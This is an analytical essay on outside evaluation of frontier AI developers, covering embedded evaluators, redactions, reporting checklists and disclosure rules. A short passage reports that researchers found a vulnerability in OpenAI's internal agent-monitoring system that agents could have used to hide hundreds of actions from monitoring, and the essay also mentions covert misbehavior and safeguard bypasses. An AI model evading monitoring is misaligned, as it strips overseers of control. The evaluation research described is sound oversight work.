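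In mid-October, METR had proposed how to assess whether a developer's models are aligned. It said outside experimenters should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones. It also wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. OpenAI deserves some credit for saying so, although a footnote is easy to miss.

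Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor who can't see internal discussions has to rely on the company to mention them. Such messages aren't always good evidence, but an assessor has to know about them to judge that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR knew about the polls and treated the answers as very weak evidence.

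Mother Jones also criticizes OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and keeping the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. He was still glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors and valuable subjects when nobody was forcing it to.

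OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns so the industry can develop best practices. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek statements from the company about things they learn informally.

The lack of a standard could explain why the four assessors have different terms, but not why those terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. A developer doesn't need an industry standard to let an assessor read Slack, and Anthropic had announced a much broader arrangement a month earlier. OpenAI's better defence is that this is only a first phase. Transluce says both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalised the details. Apollo's four months may also be too short for its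 purpose. In an October post, summarised next to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo argued that verifying claims about covert misbehavior requires persistent as well as deep access.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators can also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details when there is enough reason, after internal approval.

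Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR's embedded team must keep its work from other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents colleagues who might have spotted mistakes from checking the team's evidence.

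Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's terms with METR are considerably more generous than OpenAI's with Transluce.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's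 rights after that review, and is also in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

"Our embedded evaluators" in a safety report could refer to people with very different degrees of freedom to disagree in public. Developers could clarify this in a few words by stating whether the evaluators needed approval to publish.

The embedded team does not appear to have published a report by late November. At that time, METR's *Updates* listed reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, but did not describe either review as the embedded team's work. SecureBio had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report before the October announcement.

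METR published a major study of Anthropic on 5 November, based on internal data and staff interviews. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The study is still the best public example of what can happen when an assessor gets deep access and the developer can redact the result.

### The argument over redaction

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. According to Infobae, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence and that the public would have to trust its judgement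 more than is ideal.

For instance, METR saw no sign of important bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, which makes it more frustrating that nobody else could examine that evidence.

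McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

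This argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic, because redactions that slow down reckless competitors also protect its lead over careful ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. That gave it another reason to guard commercial information. Readers cannot tell which of these reasons would have been enough to justify a particular redaction.

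Security is a clearer reason to restrict what assessors publish. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing the full method before that vulnerability was fixed would have helped other agents or attackers use it. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

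Hazardous knowledge raises similar concerns. If SecureBio found that a model was most helpful with one particular step in making a pathogen, publishing that step would tell malicious people where the model could help them most. An assessor could leave out the step and still publish how dangerous it judges the model to be overall and how strong its evidence is.

Trade secrets are the hardest case. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping training methods from rivals, and without some protection they would probably give fewer outsiders access. But those methods may also help explain why a model misbehaves. NDTV describes this overlap as a key sticking point between evaluators and developers. An honest developer can therefore cut evidence about a risk while intending only to protect its intellectual property.

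Assessors can partly make up for redactions by stating what kind of information the developer withheld and how much it matters to their conclusions. METR said at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report* that, unless otherwise noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its May review of Anthropic, METR also tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its views, which lets readers rely more on the passages that anyone can check.

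For the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. CNA reports that METR and Redwood had no right to disclose those redactions themselves, though they expected more transparency in future. Readers of the summary can't tell whether it leaves out technical details or a finding that would change their view of the whole system.

OpenAI's newer agreements are better in this respect. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These explanations will be more useful if they are specific. For example, Apollo could say, without revealing the redacted evidence, that it would rate the risk higher based on the published evidence alone. Readers would learn much more from this than from a statement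 that OpenAI removed some confidential evidence.

Assessors can disclose their working conditions in the same way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, begins with a statement about redactions and then says that three people worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days, whereas Apollo's team of six could put in roughly 500 over four months if everyone worked full-time. The investigators also acknowledged that they had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Readers therefore know to be more cautious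 about findings that depend on the agents' reading than about examples the investigators checked themselves.

If an assessor says the redacted evidence was unimportant, someone else with access to the unredacted report has to check that claim. In Transluce's pilot, the Safety and Security Committee will be able to do this. Transluce describes it as an independent oversight committee, but it belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. A second outside assessor, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could read the full report and publish one sentence saying whether the redactions change what readers would conclude.

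## Reporting checklists, and how published reports score on them

When a developer mentions outside testing in a safety report, it invites readers to reason that outsiders checked the model, so they can rely more on what the developer claims. This inference depends on five premises:

1. The assessor was competent to do this particular job.
2. The assessor's question was relevant to the developer's claim.
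3. The assessor had enough access, time and computing power to answer it.
4. The assessor was free to publish an unwelcome answer.
5. The published account includes everything that would change a reader's mind.

Extra confidence in one premise can't make up for another being false. If an excellent virologist spends a month testing the wrong version of a model, her skill doesn't make the result apply to the right version.

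A reader who is 90% confident in each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% confident that all five hold (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). At 80% each, the figure falls to 33%. The premises probably aren't independent, since a developer that grants generous access may also be more relaxed about publication. In that case the figure would be higher, though it could not exceed the reader's confidence in the premise they are least sure of.

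Reporting checklists list the facts that a report should state. Most of those facts help a reader test one of the premises.

| Premise | Facts that test it | An answer that should worry a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Competent assessor | Name, expertise, experience with similar models | General software testers assessed help with biological weapons |
| Relevant question | Version tested, risk in question, what the test measures | The test measured what the model can do, but the claim is about what it tends to do |
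| Enough access | Safeguards on or off, documents seen, days, computing power | Four days with the finished product only |
| Freedom to report | Who chose and paid the assessor, contract terms, publication rights | The developer had to approve the report |
| Full reporting | Limitations, redactions, who received the full version | A one-sentence summary with no figures |

### Audit cards

The audit card is the checklist that comes closest to covering all five premises. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed it in *Audit Cards* (2025) as a companion to model and system cards. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model by an organisation, including a developer's tests of its own model. A developer can publish the card separately or add the same information to its system card.

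To build the template, they reviewed 25 papers, drew out 24 recurring items and refined the result through interviews with experts. It has three principles and six features. The principles apply to every part of an assessment:

- **Justification:** the report gives reasons for the choice of methods and measures, and for how it interprets the results.
- **Assumptions:** the report states what the assessor took for granted, such as how a test result relates to events outside the test.
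- **Limitations:** the report states what weakens the findings or stops them from applying more widely.

The six features are more concrete.

| Feature | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, experience, accreditation and training; the backgrounds and perspectives on the team, in aggregate if privacy requires it |
| Evaluation scope | Version and components tested, exclusions, added tools, the threat in question, plans to repeat the test, and changes that would make the result obsolete |
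| Methodology | The set-up, why it measures the ability or risk in question, and how to interpret the scores |
| Resource access | How much of the model's inner workings the assessor could inspect, documents supplied, restrictions, time, people and computing power, and whether these were enough |
| Process integrity | How the developer chose the assessor, financial and other relationships, payment, contract limits, and any reward for finding flaws |
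| Review mechanisms | Who reviewed the work and what changed, how to send corrections, a plain summary, definitions, and who receives which findings |

Two of the less obvious items are especially useful for outside assessments. One is a statement of what would make a result obsolete, which can stop a developer from quoting an old finding about a model that has since changed. The other is an account of how the assessor was chosen, which can reveal "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an assessor likely to give the answer it wants.

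The template is weaker on assessors' freedom to report their findings. Staufer and colleagues ask about contract limits, giving non-disclosure agreements as an example, but don't ask separately whether the developer must approve publication. A developer could answer "the assessor signed a standard non-disclosure agreement" without disclosing that it can also veto publication. A yes-or-no question about publication approval would make that omission harder.

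### Twenty reports, scored

Staufer and colleagues then applied the template to 20 reports on leading models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. They gave each report a score on each of the nine fields, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The overall mean was 0.86.

Thirteen of the reports came from developers and seven from outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, which published some of its reports jointly with its US counterpart. The first column of figures below gives the published means. The other two give the mean for each group, calculated from the individual scores.

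| Field | All 20 reports | 13 developer reports | 7 assessor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Limitations | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Auditor identity | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Evaluation scope | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Methodology | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Resource access | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Process integrity | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
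| Review mechanisms | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.43 |

(The published mean for assumptions looks like a small slip, because the individual scores average 0.60.)

Seven reports are too few to support fine comparisons, but none of the outside assessors got a point for integrity, which required explaining how the developer chose them, who paid them and what their contracts allowed. Readers need these facts to judge whether an outsider was free to criticize the company. Three developer reports got a point, but Staufer and colleagues note that the details tended to concern people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not the assessors. So the survey found almost no evidence for or against the fourth premise.

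The reports scored little better on the third premise. Only 7 of the 20 described the assessors' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time. Twelve gave some information about the assessors' expertise, but only 3 described their backgrounds. None specified what would make the findings obsolete.

The mean score for review was a respectable 1.10, even though only six reports described any form of review. This feature also covers summaries, definitions and contact details, so a report could presumably get a point without stating whether anyone had checked the work.

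A bigger problem is that averaging across fields lets high scores on some offset zeros on others. Apollo Research's report had one of the higher averages, 1.22, with full marks for justification, limitations, scope, methodology and review, but it scored 0 for identity, access and integrity. A reader who needs all five premises can't make up for a missing one with more detail on another. It may be more informative to count the reports that give at least some information on every field. Only two of the 20 do, both papers on Google's Gemini models.

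Google DeepMind's scores also varied too much for one report to represent the whole company. Its four reports averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication.

All these scores measure reporting, not the quality of the work. A report would get full marks for the item on outside review if it said that nobody had reviewed its findings and justified this. An excellent test with a two-line write-up would score close to zero. A low score therefore means that readers can't judge the work, not that the work was bad. The scale is also coarse, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. Eight reports got full marks for limitations, though some went into far more detail than others.

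Reports may have left out so much partly because few laws, guidelines or company policies called for it. Of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for reporting on integrity and 2 for reporting on access and resources. None of the six developers' own policies covered access. One interviewee mentioned lack of time and a belief that technical details were enough to show a test's quality. Researchers' advice isn't always followed either. Assumptions were a central concern in 23 of the 25 papers behind the template, yet reports still did badly on them.

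The newest report in the survey is from February 2025, so the low scores for access and integrity may not describe current practice. METR, for example, now often discloses its payment terms, redactions and working time.

### STREAM and tests for chemical and biological misuse

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) goes into much more detail on one kind of test, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. It doesn't cover red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

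The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some of the authors work for METR and SecureBio, which themselves assess models.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should state | Where outsiders may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the results that would rule it in or out, an example question | – |
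| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, scoring, quality checks, how people or a model graded answers | Experts who grade: who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact version, active safeguards, techniques used to get the model's best performance | – |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | – |
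| Baseline | 5 | How people performed on the test, or another comparison | People who took the test: who they were and how the organisers recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion, evidence that would overturn it, predictions, time allowed for interpretation, disagreements | An assessor who disagreed with the developer |

At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one test, because some depend on whether its grading is human or automated and whether it has a human baseline.

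None of the 28 criteria in the summary checklist covers who ran the test, how the developer chose them or who paid them, so a developer could satisfy every item without involving an outsider. STREAM is therefore useful for testing the second premise and parts of the third and fifth, but of very little use for the first and fourth.

STREAM gives outsiders a larger role when a developer withholds sensitive details. A detailed account of a biological test could help someone misuse a model, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer omit the sensitive details, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in its report. If the developer has provided such a statement, someone scoring the report with STREAM can count the omitted item as met.

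This compromise is sensible and would work for many of the redactions developers make. But the statement is itself an evidence review, so readers need to know the same things about its author as about any other assessor. A statement such as "An independent expert has confirmed our method" would again depend on all five premises.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied version 1 of STREAM, the latest at the time, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. Two of them scored most tests independently before the group settled disagreements. They scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and invited each company to object to the results.

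OpenAI's report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its best-documented test. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. On another biology test, OpenAI's report met only 8 of 22. These were probably some of the better reports of the time, because Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that published a lot of detail.

The three companies omitted different information. Each used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark on solving problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave a margin of uncertainty for its result but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues found that, for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion at least partially, so a developer could improve its reporting a lot by adopting its competitors' practices.

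All three reports fell short on the other seven criteria. None included an example question or full details of how testers tried to get the model to perform at its best. Nor did any say what specific evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, so readers can't tell whether any result would have led the company to call its model dangerous.

Missing human scores made a practical difference in the Gemini report. Readers could see that the new model did better than its predecessors, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

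The o3 report shows how easily readers could misinterpret an outsider's role. SecureBio created the virology test, but OpenAI ran it and asked the models to choose a single correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no improvement. SecureBio later tested the models with its recommended version, which required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden a difference between the models.

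OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so there's no reason to suspect deception. But a reader who saw SecureBio's name next to the result could easily have mistaken it for SecureBio's finding. Outsiders also created several other tests in these reports, including a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that Deloitte wrote and Anthropic used. An outside author makes a test more credible, but the organisation running the test has sole control over how it is run and whether the result is published.

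### Marking who produced a result

A simple label could prevent that confusion. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers benchmark results from many sources and marks each as first-party, third-party or collaborative. OpenAI's run of the virology test would presumably count as first-party, regardless of who wrote the questions. The tool takes most of its information from existing databases, so developers don't have to fill in another form.

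The cards also give the benchmark, section and scoring rule used for each score. Two results with the same benchmark name can come from different questions, in which case they aren't directly comparable.

Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a result. Readers can therefore almost never compare one party's result with another's.

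When several organisations reported results on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different instructions or settings, so a difference doesn't show that anyone cheated. Those settings are often missing, and in 96.5% of cases the record lacked at least one basic item needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these items and the developers 0.0%.

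So outsiders disclosed more about their settings than developers did, but still not very much. The study covers general benchmark results, most of them unrelated to dangerous abilities, and safety reports may contain more detail.

The label identifies only who produced a result. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve for publication, would get the same "third-party" label as a university's test of a freely downloadable model. Readers would need a second label to learn whether the developer could have blocked publication.

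### AEF-1 and the conditions assessors work under

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to standardise working conditions with *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Such a standard is valuable because assessors have to agree on access and publication rights before they start. An audit card is filled in afterwards, when it is too late to ask for more time. NPR reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and have less power than the companies they assess.

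Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its OpenAI pilot, but its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the Forum. The plan is therefore weak evidence that assessors with no role in the Forum would adopt the standard.

Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the AEF-1 standard's rules on conflicts of interest in detail in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. By his reading, the standard includes a check on employment but doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Assessors must disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an assessor. He also thinks it is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

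To show how the gaps could combine, he invents an assessor who leaves a developer, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with funding from their father's charity. Midway through an evaluation, the developer offers him a well-paid job.

Bak-Coleman considers the evaluations "clearly captured" by the industry, but most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask assessors whether they have worked for the developer in the past two years or are discussing a job there. His remaining objection, that developers can use the promise of future access to influence today's findings, is much harder to address because a developer can stop inviting an assessor without giving a reason. The assessor can disclose this pressure, as METR has, but disclosure won't remove it.

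The AI Evaluator Forum has also published an open letter about outsiders who work inside developers, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The signatories say that embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms. They also say that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. Each developer should embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

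Transluce's pilot, announced two months later, meets the conditions on payment and on disclosing terms. Transluce also says it has editorial control, but OpenAI's redactions and the ban on publishing results about internal models make it hard to call that full control. The letter's signatories may have asked for more than assessors can currently get, which is reasonable for an open letter. Readers can use such a list to see which conditions an assessor had to give up.

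### What assessors should share, and with whom

Government institutes also give advice on reporting. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests of language models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is broader and applies to developers, outside assessors, governments and independent researchers.

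The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators disclose at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- the exact model or system and its settings
- uncertainty and other limits on how to interpret the result
- any potential conflicts of interest

Its example of uncertainty applies to many results in safety reports. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% range for its performance on similar questions is 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may be no better, but without the range, a developer could present the four extra correct answers as progress.

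The institute also says evaluators should explain how much of the automated scoring people checked. If one model judges whether another has refused a dangerous request, it may make the same mistake hundreds of times. Human spot checks can catch this, so readers need to know whether anyone did them.

AISI describes the guidance as a case for maximum transparency, although much of it concerns what to withhold. AISI calls this *selective disclosure* and says evaluators should withhold dangerous technical content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that might end up in a future model's training data. A model trained on the questions could do well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

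How much evaluators share should depend on the audience. The public should get enough detail to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. When evaluators can't publish a set of questions, the institute suggests that they explain how they created and checked it, perhaps with artificial examples.

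Suppose an assessor finds a way around a model's safeguards. It could give the developer the exact wording of the attack, give a government institute the method and results, and tell the public that the attack worked in 18 of 50 attempts on the release version. Readers would get the figures they need to judge the risk, without the details an attacker needs. This is much better than telling the public only that the assessor found "some weaknesses".

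Selective disclosure only works if readers of the public version are told truthfully what is missing. The institute wants evaluators to be explicit about the different levels of disclosure, but its five minimum disclosures do not include a list of redactions or the developer's publication rights. In its section on conflicts of interest, it asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. An evaluator could describe that relationship accurately without telling readers that the developer had approved every sentence.

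The guidance also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or hold back innovation. Gaming is possible because a developer that knows it will be scored on mentioning nine fields can mention all nine in vague terms. This is one reason to publish the judgement behind each score as well as the total.

### One passage, scored

The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 contains an example of such a judgement. After determining that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers, Anthropic adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

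The scores below apply the audit-card scale to this passage alone.

| Field | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0 | No explanation of why the outside tests bear on the determination |
| Assumptions | 0 | None stated, although performance on test tasks may not match performance in real research |
| Limitations | 0 | No caveat about the outside testing |
| Auditor identity | 0 | "External" is the only description |
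| Evaluation scope | 1 | The determination shows the general question, but not which parts the outsiders tested |
| Methodology | 0 | "Testing" could mean almost any method |
| Resource access | 0 | No information on time, access or safeguards |
| Process integrity | 0 | No information on selection, payment or publication rights |
| Review mechanisms | 0 | No indication that anyone reviewed the outsiders' work |

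The total is 1 out of 18, an average of 0.11. This isn't comparable with the survey's mean of 0.86, because Staufer and colleagues scored whole reports, while this passage comes from an executive summary, which has to be short. A different scorer might give the passage 0 for scope, or a point for justification because Anthropic at least links the testing to a conclusion.

Readers can find the names of two evaluators elsewhere, along with what METR measured, what it did not try to verify, and its payment policy. These facts would add one point each for identity, methodology, limitations and integrity, raising the total to at least 5. Anthropic could have put most of them in the summary without revealing anything confidential.

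A passage doesn't have to be long to say something about every field. In this invented example, fewer than 80 words are enough for at least a minimal score on all nine:

> Harrow Labs, which specialises in testing AI on research tasks, assessed the release version of the model for 15 working days with safeguards off. We chose Harrow and paid it nothing. It used 20 tasks because they resemble our engineers' work, and the model completed six. Harrow assumed that these results would carry over to longer projects but did not test this. We could redact trade secrets but could not block the report, which a second assessor reviewed.

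A reader can now disagree with specific points, for example by arguing that 15 days was too short or that the untested longer projects matter most. She still has to trust that the account is true, since a dishonest developer could write the same paragraph. Staufer and colleagues say that a reporting checklist can't solve this problem, and that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. If Harrow published its own account, readers could at least compare the two.

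### Where no checklist applies

The checklists work best for tests that produce a result and are less helpful for reviews of a developer's evidence. An audit card has places for the reviewer's identity, access and contract, but its questions about test set-ups and scores don't fit these reviews. It would be more useful to know which of the developer's claims the reviewer accepted, which it doubted, and what it asked to see but didn't get.

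The checklists also largely omit audits of a whole company. Staufer and colleagues designed their template for audits of models, which they distinguish from audits of governance. To report on whether a company follows its own security rules, an auditor would need fields for sites visited, staff interviewed and records sampled.

The checklists cover consultation the least. STREAM comes closest to covering it, with questions about who the expert graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. Answering those questions would have improved OpenAI's account of the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers, but STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. None of the checklists has a question about what advice a developer received, what it changed as a result or what advice it rejected.

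The question bank in the first row comes from Feffer and colleagues' study of red-teaming.

| Checklist | Red-teaming | Third-party evaluation | Audit | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming question bank | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audit cards | Yes | Yes | Audits of models, not of company governance | No |
| STREAM, version 1 | No | Chemical and biological benchmarks only | No | Only experts who grade answers or take the test |
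| AEF-1 | Not named in its title | Yes, for working conditions | Not named in its title | No |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Benchmark results only | No | No |
| Canadian guidance | Partly, mainly on what to withhold | Yes | No | No |

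## What laws and public commitments require developers to disclose

Developers face no legal penalty for ignoring a voluntary checklist. Laws and public commitments could require them to disclose the same facts, but most current ones require far less information than an audit card contains.

One way to measure a disclosure duty is to write the shortest true statement that would satisfy it, as the invented examples below do. Developers usually write more, but a reader can't count on more from a developer with something to hide. A court or regulator might require more in some cases.

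| Instrument | Whom it covers | Who sees the disclosure | Start | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that agreed to them | The public, with more detail for governments | May 2024 | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that choose to answer | The public | 2025 | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Depends on what the companies publish | September 2026 | None in law |
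| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | The public | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Promises without penalties

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to explain how governments, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks. They also promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety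 commitments*.

In the first promise, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". This qualifier weakens the promise, because a company could keep the promise by writing "No outsiders take part in our risk assessments" or, if it does use outsiders, "Independent experts help us assess risks."

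The same clause also covers how outsiders are involved in judging whether a company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Readers of a full answer on the second point would learn whether anyone outside the company had checked its conduct, which is close to what an audit does. But nobody can penalise a company for giving little detail. Companies can also withhold details of their safety process from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly reports that they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as governments.

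The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7 countries, is a questionnaire that asks whether and how independent outside expertise informs an organisation's work on risks. Because the answers are open-ended, companies may not provide comparable facts. A company could simply write that independent experts advise it on risks. OpenAI gave counts of people, languages and countries. Those figures show that it looked beyond its own staff and beyond English, but not what the outsiders concluded.

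President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Forbes reported in *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A company could point to its commitment by writing "We have appointed an external auditor" without saying what the auditor examined or whether the company passed.

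### What the EU asks for, and who gets to read it

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act contains few provisions on outside involvement. Developers must describe external adversarial testing in their technical documentation "where applicable", and they keep that documentation for the authorities.

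The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, contains the details. Developers can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. A company that doesn't sign has none of the duties below but must still comply with the Act.

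The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories, with two exceptions, to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it internally.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences likely to raise the risk. This should exempt many small models but few flagships, since companies build flagships to be more capable than earlier models.

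A developer is also exempt if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could be broad, because few organisations can do this work and the developer decides what terms to offer them. If a firm turns down a contract because the time is too short or the publication rights are too weak, the developer might still be exempt.

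If a developer appoints evaluators, it has to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Otherwise, a company could train its next model on an evaluator's private questions.

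The developer then describes the outside work in its Model Report, a confidential document for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The Model Report has to include:

- any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- an explanation of why the developer chose those evaluators
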